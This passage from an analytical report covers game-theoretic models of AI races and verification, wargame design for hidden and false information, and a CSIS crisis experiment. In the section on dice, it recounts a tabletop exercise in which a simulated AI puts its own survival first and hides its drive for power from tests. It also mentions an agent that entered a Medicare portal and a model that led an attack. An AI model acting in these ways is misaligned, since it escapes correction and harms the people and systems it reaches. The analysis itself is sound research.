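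Accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the danger lowers it by c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The gain is then 0.25 × 80, or 20, before subtracting c. The table shows a country's expected payoff when c is 10 and when it is 30.

| What the country and its rival do | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 60 | 60 |
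| The country accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |

If the harm from the danger is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although they could have had 60 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back gives little assurance because each side would gain by breaking it. If the harm is 30, the situation is a coordination game. Each country does best by matching its rival, so both holding back and both accelerating are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

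Some heads of AI companies have described their position in the second way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement to pause.

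The RAND report assumes that both countries perceive the same cost, c. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the assumption of complete information. If the countries can perceive different costs, one false belief can cause a lot of damage. Suppose the true cost is 30 but Velia believes it is 10. Velia accelerates regardless. Norland, which perceives the cost correctly, does better by accelerating too, and both end up with 30.

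Doubt about a rival can be enough to start a race. Suppose Norland does not know whether Velia underrates the danger and will always accelerate, or sees the danger and will hold back. With the payoffs above, Norland should hold back only if it puts the chance that Velia is reckless below one in three. Above that, Norland will accelerate and add to the danger even if it fully understands it. A cautious Velia faces the same calculation about Norland, so two careful governments can race because each suspects the other of being careless. Informing both about the risk will not stop this unless each also knows that the other has been convinced.

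Two related models change the stakes. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the countries can also sabotage each other, and a single round ends in mutual sabotage even though both would grow most by cooperating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds uncertainty about whether superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is possible. A front-runner that is sure of winning may well race, but no country can be sure of winning if there is enough uncertainty.

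### Restraint that nobody can see

Countries don't choose their pace once and for all, and in a longer game today's cheating can be punished tomorrow. Abraham and colleagues also model a race in rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. If both countries commit to one pace for the whole race, holding back is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns in the meantime if both hold back, and F is what it earns if it alone accelerates. With the earlier figures, a danger cost of 10 and C greater than F by 2, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below one in six. The condition asks a good deal, because a company that sells each new model usually earns more in the meantime by hurrying. Threats can substitute for patience. If both sides will accelerate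 for ever after the first violation, restraint can survive even where hurrying pays in the short run, provided AGI still seems far away and mutual restraint pays better in the meantime than a mutual race.

A threat of this kind deters only cheating that is noticed. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Sytsma and Moon (2026), drops the assumption that each side can see what the other does. In their model, each state first decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what it wants for domestic reasons. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply with an agreement to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret.

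Domestic oversight comes first because a state cannot prove to a rival what it does not know itself. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, and in that time a government that relied on the company for information could not honestly have certified anything about the agent. Sytsma and Moon recommend licences, audits, incident reports and registers of computing power, and say states should treat these as part of their security. The side with more to lose from openness determines how much mutual restraint is possible, so a state can benefit from helping a rival build up its oversight.

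Fear of catastrophe prevents some cheating, since the cheating state would suffer too. But only detection can deter a state that cheats just to reach AGI first, and detection deters less as AGI seems closer. For illustration, suppose a state gains 10 from a secret dash for AGI, but loses 4 for each year left before AGI if it is caught and the agreement ends. If detection is certain, a state with five years to go would lose 20, so it complies. With two years to go it would lose only 8, so it cheats. It also cheats with five years to go if the chance of detection is only 40%, because its expected loss is again 8. The state's intentions are the same in all three cases. RAND advises states to prepare penalties that would still hurt a cheating state after AGI arrives, and to do this while existing threats can back them up.

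In an essay published by Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger lies in a long period of technological ambiguity before AGI, when rivals are likely to miscalculate, and that faster progress could therefore be stabilising. In the RAND model, by contrast, agreements are weakest in the final stretch. Both could be true, since a long wait gives states more chances to misjudge each other but also more time to punish cheating, yet they have opposite implications for policy.

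Fudenberg and Koh look at how quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped. In their model, two firms advance a technology until each irrevocably decides to stop. Further progress raises a firm's profits but also the chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm whose rival has stopped should continue as long as the proportional gain in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster. For example, it should continue if another month would add 3% to all its future profits and carry a 2% chance of disaster, and stop if those figures were reversed. When both firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither continues past the point where the risk starts to exceed the gain, because each knows that the other will see it stop and will stop too.

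If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops may wait a long time for the other to respond. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. If detection is fast enough, both firms stop, though each would prefer to stop second. Under some further assumptions about profits, the overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in detection.

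Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. If trust is high, two rational firms almost never race forever. Better detection does not always help, because it reduces what a firm loses by waiting to see whether its rival stops first. At intermediate trust, a modest improvement in detection can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, and a larger one restores it.

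Firms also differ in what there is to detect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the gap between the systems companies have released and those they keep to themselves by assuming that new capabilities become visible, profitable and risky only after a delay. The delay in visibility is realistic, but the delay in risk is harder to accept after an unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face.

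### Why rivals hide and exaggerate

Rivals could avoid many of these troubles by telling each other the truth. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon explained why they often cannot. War is costly, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He gave three reasons why rational states might still fail to reach one: they have private information and incentives to misrepresent it, they cannot commit to keeping a bargain, or the thing in dispute cannot be divided.

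Suppose Norland and Velia dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Norland believes it has a 70% chance of winning, which makes war worth 60 to it, so it will concede at most 40. Velia has a secret AI system that gives it a 60% chance of winning, which makes war worth 50 to it, so it refuses 40. If Norland knew about the system, it would value war at only 30 and could offer Velia 60, which both would prefer to fighting. Velia can announce that it has the system, but it would gain from saying so even if it didn't, so Norland has no reason to believe it. Proof might convince Norland, but it might also show Norland how to defeat the system.

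*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, examines when a state should reveal a secret capability. The capability can win concessions only if the other side learns of it, but that knowledge may allow the other side to copy or counter it. According to the summary in Jensen's *Technological Competition* (2024), the paper argues that a state has more reason to reveal a capability that is not unique and that an adversary would find hard to counter. This reasoning could favour hiding some AI capabilities and revealing others. A model that exploits one particular flaw in a network loses its value once the network's owner repairs the flaw, so its developer should keep it secret. A general advantage in computing power persists after others learn of it, so its owner can reveal it.

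Earlier work dealt mostly with peacetime, but Jensen's report from the CSIS Futures Lab examines when a state should reveal a new weapon during a crisis. The lab's formal model of a crisis between an aggressor and a defender gives three reasons to do so. First, revealing the weapon can substitute for direct military pressure by lowering the rival's estimate of its own chances, so that it backs down. Second, it can reduce risk when a rival that is willing to gamble is pushing the crisis towards war. Third, it can compensate for setbacks in another conflict that might otherwise make the state look weak to its rival.

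All three depend on the rival believing what it sees. By Bayes' rule, a demonstration is weak evidence of strength if a weak state could have staged the same one, and an AI demonstration may be easier to fake than a missile test. A company can choose the tasks, hide the failures and let people secretly help the system.

Secrecy can prevent a race as well as preserve surprise. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it, but South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were and did not start a race. In terms of the race models, secrecy kept a small gap from setting one off. In the same models, however, secrecy makes weak rivals who fear the worst more dangerous.

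### The missile gap

The American fear of a missile gap was of this kind. In October 1957, the month Sputnik 1 was launched, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders exaggerated deliberately, hoping that the Americans would think themselves far behind, give up the race and accept Soviet demands. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959.

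The United States reacted by building missiles as fast as it could. When it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The bluff had brought about the American superiority that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid. The build-up continued even after the estimates were corrected, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. The programme was already under way, and correcting the estimates could not return the Soviet Union to the position it would have held had it kept quiet.

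Emery-Xu and colleagues read the episode as a race under private information, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes more risks. They suggest that the Americans might not have taken those risks had the Soviet Union backed up its claims. Sputnik makes that doubtful, because it was a real and public demonstration of Soviet skill and it made the United States hurry. Proof of how few missiles the Soviet Union had would have reassured the Americans more, but Khrushchev could not offer it without giving up his bluff. The episode also only partly fits the model, which is about cutting corners on safety, while the Americans were mainly building more weapons.

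The missile gap shows a limit of this approach. In a Bayesian equilibrium, a state discounts its rival's boasts if the rival gains from boasting. American analysts knew that Khrushchev had every reason to exaggerate, yet the Air Force still estimated the Soviet force at many times its real size. Caution may explain some of this, since underestimating the Soviet Union seemed more dangerous than overestimating it. Albert Einstein regretted a similar error, saying in a remark published in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

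### Predictions for a game to test

The race models predict that disclosure will reduce spending on safety when rivals are close in capability and increase it when they are far apart. A control team could test this by running four versions of a closed game, with the rivals close together or far apart and each side told or not told the other's capability. Players would need a fixed budget to divide between speed and safety, so that the team could measure corner-cutting. The games with rivals far apart would be the most informative, because the models disagree about them. If the briefing makes the rivals bitter enemies, *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a laggard will give up, while *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that it will gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines whether people in a simplified race respond mainly to the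 level of risk, their own taste for it or their position in the race, and it points to position, as its title indicates.

Wargame designers could vary how decisive players believe a lead in AI to be without changing the facts of the game. One group would read that a small lead will settle the contest and another that luck will play a large part, while the umpires use the same odds for both. The first group should cut more corners, and publishing capabilities should harm that group more.

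To test the RAND account of acceleration, the control team would ask players before each move how dangerous they think AGI is and how likely they think the rival is to accelerate. If only fear of AGI determines their choice, frightened players will hold back. If the coordination game describes their choice better, frightened players who distrust their rival will accelerate as readily as players who see little danger. A record of moves alone could not distinguish these explanations, because a reckless team and a frightened team that distrusts its rival would both accelerate.

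A wargame about verification needs several turns and a way for teams to cheat in secret. Cheating should increase as AGI approaches, so a group that knows when AGI will arrive should cheat more in the last turns than a group that does not. Fudenberg and Koh's prediction about detection is the least intuitive and the easiest to miss. Early stopping may be rarest at intermediate detection speeds, which a designer would skip by comparing only slow and fast detection.

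Concealment is easier to study in a game than in history because the control team knows who is bluffing. Theory predicts that teams with weak AI will exaggerate its capabilities and that teams with a strong but easily countered system will hide it. If their opponents reason as the theory assumes, they will discount any claim that a weak team could have made just as easily. The missile gap suggests that opponents will instead believe too many of these claims, especially frightening ones.

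## How game designers reproduce missing and false information

To test predictions like these, a control team has to hide facts from players who may be in the next room, and sometimes make them believe false things. The Prussian *Kriegsspiel* of 1824 already had ways of doing both. Players gave written orders for their troops to an umpire, who alone moved the pieces, as he thought the troops would have carried out the orders. He kept a piece on the map only while both sides could see the troops it represented, and removed it when they marched out of the enemy's sight.

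Players on the same side could not talk to each other. They sent written messages through the umpire, who could hold a message for a turn or two, lose it, or give it to the enemy, as might happen to a message carried by a rider on a battlefield. A commander could therefore act on a subordinate's report that was no longer true. In 1876 a Prussian general, Julius von Verdy du Vernois, proposed dropping the dice and the tables of losses but keeping the umpire and the concealment.

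Designers of games about AI have to decide for themselves what information leaks out, how late and how accurately. An umpire can tell from the terrain whether a hill hides a regiment, but has no rule that simple for what a spy would learn about an AI model on a company's own computers.

### Separate briefings and hidden moves

The handbook of Wargame Developments (2019), an association of wargamers, has separate entries for hidden briefings, hidden set-up and hidden movement. With separate briefings, each team reads a packet containing only what its own government would know, such as the test results of its own model and a rough estimate of the rival's. This produces incomplete information and also lets organisers give groups different treatments, as CSIS did.

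Players can disagree for reasons other than what is in their packets. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019), an account of a role-play game about the future of AI, cites older experiments in which people with the same data made different forecasts depending on the role they were playing. If Norland's players rate Velia's AI lower than Velia's own players do, part of the gap may come from their roles. Organisers can measure that part by giving another group the same roles and identical packets. Players also bring in what they have read, so someone playing the United States may trust a recent article about Chinese AI more than the briefing. Fictional countries reduce this problem, but players then have less idea of how their government would behave.

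Designers create imperfect information by hiding players' moves from one another. In the game that Avin and colleagues describe, each turn had time for negotiation, private actions and public actions, and the facilitator then told everyone how the world had changed. A government could start a research project in private while publicly promising restraint. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, a program in which people or language models can play any role, including the control team's. In its crisis game, the leaders of two fictional countries state their plans without seeing each other's.

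A hidden move can affect the other side's decisions only if they can detect some sign of it. In a chess variant that Henry Michael Temple derived from *Kriegsspiel* in 1899, players see only their own pieces, but the umpire tells them when a move they attempt is illegal, so a player whose bishop cannot advance learns that something is in the way. A game about AI needs similar clues, such as a jump in a rival's electricity use or a group of its researchers who stop publishing. By choosing the clues, the designer also chooses how hard it is to keep a secret, which may be what the game is meant to study.

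### Reports that may be wrong

An intelligence report that states its odds of being correct gives players incomplete information they can weigh. About seven in ten reports marked 70% likely have to be true in the game. A control team that runs a scenario only once cannot show that its odds are accurate, and players who doubt them may ignore them. Vaguer reports produce something closer to deep uncertainty. One of Avin and colleagues' games ended in 2035 with news that several sources had confirmed the existence of AGI. The sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%, which was wide enough for a president to justify nearly opposite policies.

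The control team can create a false belief by planting a false report, an inject that it knows to be untrue but presents as fact. The report should look like every true report in the game, as the mistaken report about the Chinese cargo ship did. But wargamers expect tricks, and players who suspect one will doubt the report instead of believing it, so organisers have to ask players what they believe before revealing that the report was false. The trick also becomes less effective with use, since players who catch the control team in one lie may distrust the rest of the briefing.

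Designers can let the opposing team supply the false information. If Velia's players publish false test results, Norland's players have a rival to blame instead of the organisers. The drawback is that Velia's players may decide to be honest, or may lie so clumsily that nobody believes them.

Honest reports can still mislead people if they are delayed or filtered. In *AI and Wargaming*, a review for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) point out that a commander in the computer wargames they examined sees everything that any unit sees. A real commander depends on what units report, and a unit under surprise attack will first report the attack and a rough guess at the enemy's strength, leaving out much else. A late report gives the commander imperfect information, and leads to a false belief if the commander assumes it is current. Goodman and colleagues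 expected that future computer wargames would need similar limits on what commanders can see.

Facts can also fail to reach a company's decision-makers, as at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. A designer could reproduce this by giving one fact to a player in the role of a safety engineer and letting her decide whether to tell the chief executive. This shows the organisers how information gets lost inside a company, but only if an engineer keeps quiet. An umpire who withholds the fact himself can ensure that it never reaches the chief executive, but he has to read and forward every message, which slows the game, and he learns nothing about why people keep quiet.

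An AI assistant can also act as a filter. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes games in which intelligence officers use AI assistants in their work. The control team in such a game could put a known error into an assistant's answer and see whether anyone catches it.

### Dice for progress and dice for safety

Some designers make technological progress random. In a later version of their game, Avin and colleagues gave each organisation a limited stock of "talent" to assign to research projects, and players rolled one die for each unit assigned. If a project succeeds when at least one die shows a six, a laboratory with six dice succeeds 67% of the time and one with three dice 42%. In about one turn in seven, the smaller laboratory succeeds and the larger one fails. Players who know these odds can calculate their risk, but if the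 organisers keep the odds secret, the players are closer to deep uncertainty.

A lucky throw of the dice can decide a whole game. Goodman and colleagues give the example of troops who spot a well-camouflaged tank column from far off, which might happen in 5% of games and change the result completely. A computer can average the results over thousands of runs, but organisers of games with human players usually manage only a few. Goodman and colleagues advise them to identify such events so that they can decide whether to branch the game and play the more typical course as well. An early breakthrough in AI is an event of this kind. But organisers who always follow the typical course will never see how governments cope with a surprise, which is often what their sponsor wants to know.

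Designers can also use dice to decide whether an AI in the game is safe. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recounts playing the AI in a tabletop exercise with about a dozen participants, based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI surpasses humans by the end of 2027. At the start he rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. As long as only the AI's player knows the result of such a roll, the other players have incomplete information about a system they may have to rely on.

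The other players need some way to investigate the AI, and the control team has to decide how well it works. In another run of the exercise, American companies missed the AI's drive for power because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided anyway. Having a human play the AI is another weakness. Adler remarks that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's, and he was presumably worse at hiding them too. Players who know that dice decide the AI's values will also be suspicious from the start, perhaps more than a real government would be.

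### Settling the truth before or during play

Some games fix the ground truth before the players form beliefs about it. In *Kriegsspiel*, a regiment was behind the hill whether or not anyone looked for it, and Adler rolled dice to set the ground truth before the first round. Other games leave much of it open. In the early version of Avin and colleagues' game, players chose their own roles and could attempt almost anything, and the results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", his own picture of how AI and politics work.

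When a language model runs the control team in Snow Globe, it makes up even more. After each round, the program instructs the model to combine the players' plans into one story and to "include unexpected consequences". Hogan and Brennen argue that open-ended play depends on language models' tendency to invent things, which is a fault in most other uses. It can also be a fault in Snow Globe, because the model sometimes invents plans that no player made.

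A wargame can show that players were wrong only if its designers fix the truth before play begins. Suppose Norland's players become convinced that Velia is close to AGI and sabotage its computers. If the umpire has not yet decided how close Velia is, he can now rule that it was nearly finished, making the players look far-sighted, or that it was years away, making them look reckless. Their belief was neither true nor false when they acted. The ruling may also depend on how persuasively they argued, so a confident team could be ruled right more often simply because it was confident.

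Avin and colleagues reveal any hidden facts in a discussion straight after play. This can show that a player held a false belief only if the facilitator had decided the fact before the player formed that belief. A dated note in a sealed envelope shows when the fact was decided, so nobody has to rely on the facilitator's memory. Organisers need such notes only for the facts they want to study and can improvise the rest. When dice decide an outcome during play, a player can be wrong about the odds if the organisers fixed them beforehand, but not about the result, which does not exist until the roll.

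Fixing the truth makes a game less flexible. Eventually someone asks a question the designer did not foresee, such as whether Velia's chief scientist is thinking of defecting. The umpire then has to invent an answer that neither contradicts the contents of the envelope nor reveals them.

### The organisers do not know either

When organisers seal an envelope containing a date for AGI or the odds of losing control of it, the figure is still their own guess, so a player whose estimate differs from it may still be right about the real world.

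Such guesses can shape a game's main lessons. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their game assumes fairly rapid AI progress, although experts disagree about the pace. They chose this assumption partly because role-play works well for exploring large changes, partly for drama, and partly because leaders most need to prepare if the changes come soon. They tell players about this bias after every game. In the exercise that Adler describes, AI capabilities grow at the speed in the organisers' forecast. If players run out of time to negotiate a treaty, that result reflects the forecast, since a slower one might have given them years.

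Players may not see the assumptions built into a game. OpAnalytics notes that elaborate combat simulations resemble the old rigid rulebooks, except that the rules are hidden in algorithms and data. A player can therefore object only to the result, whereas an officer of the 1820s who thought a table of losses was absurd could point to the line he disputed.

Designers can vary an uncertain rule between groups, for example by telling half of them that rushing an AI project carries a 10% chance of disaster and the other half that it carries 50%. If both halves make much the same choices, those choices do not depend on the number. But every variation divides the players into smaller groups, and two uncertain rules with two settings each need four versions of the game. It is easier to let everyone finish and then work out the result of the final move under both rules, which shows how much the ending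 depends on the designers' guess. This does not work for earlier moves, because a different result in the second turn would have changed what players did in the third.

Designers can also offer several technological paths. Avin and colleagues drew a technology tree, in which progress on earlier technologies unlocks later ones, so players could steer towards different futures. Many players found the number of options overwhelming. Some chose at random, some took the first option that seemed good enough, and some fixed on one distant technology. Avin and colleagues suspect that real decision-makers might react similarly, but concede that the game's mechanics are partly responsible. RAND avoids the problem by building each *Day After AGI* exercise around a single acute crisis. Participants then have less to take in, but they cannot steer away from a path they find implausible.

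Expert umpires can rule on moves that no table covers, but they may disagree. Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022), in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*, describe a 2022 forum that included a session titled "SME-on-SME Violence in War Games" (SME means subject-matter expert). Results may vary with the umpire if different experts umpire different runs, while using one expert for every run makes the results consistent but repeats that expert's errors. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, concludes that each adjudication method has strengths and weaknesses. Avin and colleagues ask players afterwards to record any rulings they disagree with, which at least identifies the contested ones. Having two experts rule separately on the same move would provide a better check, but it would require twice as many experts and slow the game.

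Designers can use language models to test rules before people play. Hogan and Brennen ran their crisis 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run with two doves, in 4 with a dove and a hawk, and in 14 with two hawks. Such runs could show which rules affect the ending most, so that designers can focus the human games on those. But the language model supplies both the players' behaviour and the umpire's judgement, so its assumptions affect both. Hogan and Brennen caution against taking the raw probabilities too seriously.

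### A small game in full

In an invented game about how a government treats uncertain intelligence on a rival, three people play Norland's cabinet and three play Velia's. The teams sit in separate rooms, and the control team carries everything between them. Velia is either close to AGI (it will finish within a year) or far from it (at least five years away). Velia's players know which, but Norland's know only that one in four rivals in Velia's position is close, and that intelligence reports are right 80% of the time whether Velia is close or far.

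The organisers plan 20 games, each with different players, for a total of 120 people. They seal the truth for each game in an envelope. Rolling dice to decide whether each report is correct could easily produce too many or too few correct reports across only 20 games, so the organisers make exactly 80% of the first reports correct.

| Truth in the envelope | First report is "close" | First report is "far" | Games |
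|---|---|---|---|
| Velia is close | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Velia is far | 3 | 12 | 15 |

Seven Norland teams receive a report that Velia is close, and it is correct for four of them, so a team that reasons well should put the chance that Velia is close at 57%. A team can easily answer 80% by mistaking the report's reliability for this chance and forgetting how rare close rivals are. If the organisers had made close and far rivals equally common, 80% would have been correct, and they could not have distinguished careful teams from careless ones. A team told that Velia is far should put the chance that it is close at 1 in 13, or 8%.

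The game has three turns of four months each. In every turn, each team divides ten points between speed and safety. At the end of each of the first two turns, each team also issues a public statement, which may be false. In the first turn, Norland can give up one of its points to get a second report from another source. In the third turn, Norland decides whether to offer Velia a joint pause, carry on as before or sabotage Velia's computers.

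| Turn | What Norland sees | What Velia sees | What the organisers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The one-in-four odds and the first report | Whether Velia is close, and that Norland has received a report | Norland's estimate, Velia's guess at that estimate, how both spend their points, and whether Norland buys a second report |
| 2 | The second report, if bought, and then Velia's first statement | Norland's first statement | Norland's estimate before and after reading the statement, and whether the statement was true |
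| 3 | Velia's second statement, and how Velia divided its points in turn 1 | Norland's second statement, and how Norland divided its points in turn 1 | Final estimates, Norland's decision and its reasons |

The second report is also right 80% of the time, and the control team throws a die to decide whether it is. If both reports are "close", Norland's estimate should rise to 84%. If they conflict, it should return to 25%, and if both are "far", it should fall to 2%. These figures hold only if the two sources err independently. If both had relied on the same defector, the second report would add nothing. The organisers ask for Norland's estimate before handing over Velia's statement so that they can measure the statement's effect separately from that of the reports.

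In the third turn, each team learns how its rival divided its points eight months earlier. Velia may have changed its allocation since then, so a Norland team that treats the old figures as current could form a false belief from accurate information.

Suppose three Norland teams all choose sabotage, and all three envelopes show that Velia was far from AGI. The first team had received two reports of "close" and estimated an 84% chance that Velia was close. It reasoned well but was unlucky, which should happen in about 3 games in 100. The second had received conflicting reports and estimated 80%, so it overrated its evidence. The third had the same conflicting reports and correctly estimated 25%, but considered even that chance too dangerous. The organisers can distinguish these cases only because they fixed the truth beforehand and asked the teams for their estimates.

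The control team still has to guess whether sabotage would succeed and whether a rushed AI would cause a disaster. It can keep these guesses from influencing the choices it is studying by withholding the results until Norland has made its final decision. Players then react to each other but never face the consequences of a disaster, so the game cannot show how they would respond to one.

The organisers could study false belief by running a second set of games in which they present the first report as fact, without mentioning the one-in-four odds or the error rate. Three Norland teams in every 20 would then receive a false report that Velia is close, and one would receive a false report that it is far. If these teams are certain of what they have read and buy fewer second reports than the teams that knew the odds, the briefing has worked as intended. If they buy as many, they probably did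 not believe the briefing.

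## When a rival's AI is unknown: the CSIS crisis experiment

Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias ran crisis games for CSIS in which 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, faced a problem much like Norland's. Only some of the players knew how far their rival, Purple State, had built AI into its armed forces and government. The researchers were interested in software that sorts intelligence, warns of attacks and advises commanders, rather than in AGI. They designed the games to isolate the effect of not knowing about a rival's AI, but the groups were small, which makes most of the results hard to interpret.

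The players represented Green State, which had a treaty to defend its small ally, Orange State. Orange was in a dispute with Purple over maritime territory. Green and Purple both had second-strike capability, so each could retaliate even after a nuclear attack. Green's standing policy was to deter Purple from acting against Orange while limiting the risk of a wider war.

The two groups sat in separate rooms, each with a facilitator. The informed group read an intelligence estimate comparing Purple's AI with Green's, while the uninformed group knew little more than that Purple had AI.

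### Three rounds

Purple's scripted moves took the players from a standoff to open war.

| Round | What Purple did | What each player chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confronted Orange in a crisis short of war | Three responses from a menu of 24 |
| 2 | Fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange | A military response, and which part of Purple's forces it should affect |
| 3 | Struck military targets across Orange and Green, and threatened wider attacks, possibly nuclear, if Green struck again | Another military response and target |

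The menu had six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic responses. CSIS graded the responses in each set from 1 (mildest) to 6 (most escalatory) so that it could compare the strength of economic measures with that of military ones.

In the second round, Orange shot down half the missiles. The rest killed up to 20 Orange military personnel and four Green advisers at the base. The players then had to choose which layer of Purple's "battle network" to attack. A battle network links the sensors that find targets, the communications that carry the data, the computers that process it, the people and software that make decisions, and the weapons. An attack on any of these layers can weaken the whole network.

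The strikes in the third round hit Green's early-warning radars, its intelligence satellites, and the airfields where it kept most of its bombers. Purple had used only conventional weapons, but it was now weakening the forces that Green would need in a nuclear war. Players had to respond without making Purple fear for its own nuclear forces. In each round they also rated the nuclear risk of their own response on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large-scale nuclear attack on civilians).

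### Where the groups behaved alike

On most measures, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups. In the first round, both groups combined several kinds of pressure. CSIS writes that no player relied on a single kind, but also that "over 60 percent" of players in each group used more than one. These statements are consistent only if the 60% refers to something narrower, such as players who chose three different kinds. The average strength of the responses did not differ significantly either.

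In the later rounds, the groups leaned towards different targets, but again not by a significant margin. The informed players preferred to attack Purple's data processing and decision-making. In discussion, however, they wanted to limit attacks on data processing, because large data centres often share sites with energy and telecommunications infrastructure and an attack could kill civilians. They were more interested in deceiving the software that advised Purple's leaders, which might slow the crisis. The uninformed players preferred to attack weapons. They could not judge what disrupting Purple's decision-making would achieve, but they knew that destroying a missile launcher would stop it from firing back.

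The groups also gave similar ratings of nuclear risk. In the second round, both expected Purple to retaliate with limited conventional strikes. In the third, both saw a greater risk of conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces.

CSIS concluded that these results run against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, and that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because Purple had AI in both treatments, which differed in what players knew about it. Testing the effect of AI itself would have required a third group facing a rival without AI, which CSIS suggests for future work.

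The scripted opponent was another obstacle. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists several ways AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous, including miscalculation by machines, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare. None of these could happen in the CSIS games, because Purple's AI never made any decisions.

The experiment was also too small for a lack of significant differences to mean much. If the groups had 14 and 15 players, a standard test comparing the share of each that saw a serious nuclear risk would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as wide as 25% against 75%. It would miss a gap of 40% against 60% about four times in five, although a gap of that size could matter a great deal to a cabinet's decision.

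Jensen had earlier drawn a similar conclusion about cyber operations from an experiment that also used a crisis between Green and Purple. In the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), he and Brandon Valeriano analysed 2,993 responses from members of the public in the United States, Russia and Israel. They varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents could use cyber operations in reply. About 10% of respondents chose to escalate, and outside Russia neither factor seemed to affect that choice. Jensen and Valeriano concluded that cyber operations are not inherently escalatory and can offer a way out of a crisis.

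The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, objected that claims about cyber options calming a crisis were extrapolations, because the researchers had not designed their studies to test them. *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) later presented evidence from an experimental wargame. The institute's objection applies equally to the claim that AI poses no risks on its own.

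The earlier survey also shows that the menu of options can affect the results. When American respondents had no cyber options, 110 chose a show of military force, compared with 66 when cyber options were available. Both groups in the CSIS games had the same menu, so the menu cannot explain why they differed. But it could have hidden a difference if players in one group wanted a response that was not on the list and had to choose something else.

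### Probing a rival

The two groups' first-round responses were similar in average strength, but CSIS noticed a difference in how the groups arrived at that average. The last row of the table is an estimate based on CSIS's percentages.

| Strength of response in round 1 | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, the mildest | 10 choices | 4 choices |
| Level 3 | 14 choices (36%) | 23 choices (60%) |
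| All other levels | About 15 choices | About 12 choices |

The informed players expected Purple's AI-enabled network to notice even a weak signal, so they could send mild ones, mostly diplomatic messages and intelligence activity, and wait for a chance to end the crisis. The uninformed players did not know what Purple would notice and chose stronger signals, partly to be understood and partly to test Purple's capabilities and resolve.

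If the two averages were exactly equal, the informed players must have balanced their additional mild responses with stronger ones. The uninformed players would then have clustered in the middle of the scale without being more aggressive overall. Alternatively, the uninformed players may have been slightly more aggressive and the experiment too small to detect it.

Probing is a reasonable response to ignorance when a strong rival and a weak one would react differently. Suppose Green thinks there is a 50% chance that Purple's AI can detect low-flying aircraft, and sends a patrol towards the border to find out. Purple would send up fighters nine times in ten if its AI had this ability, and three times in ten if it didn't, because someone might spot the patrol anyway. Green should then raise its estimate to 75% if fighters appear, or lower it to about 13% if none do.

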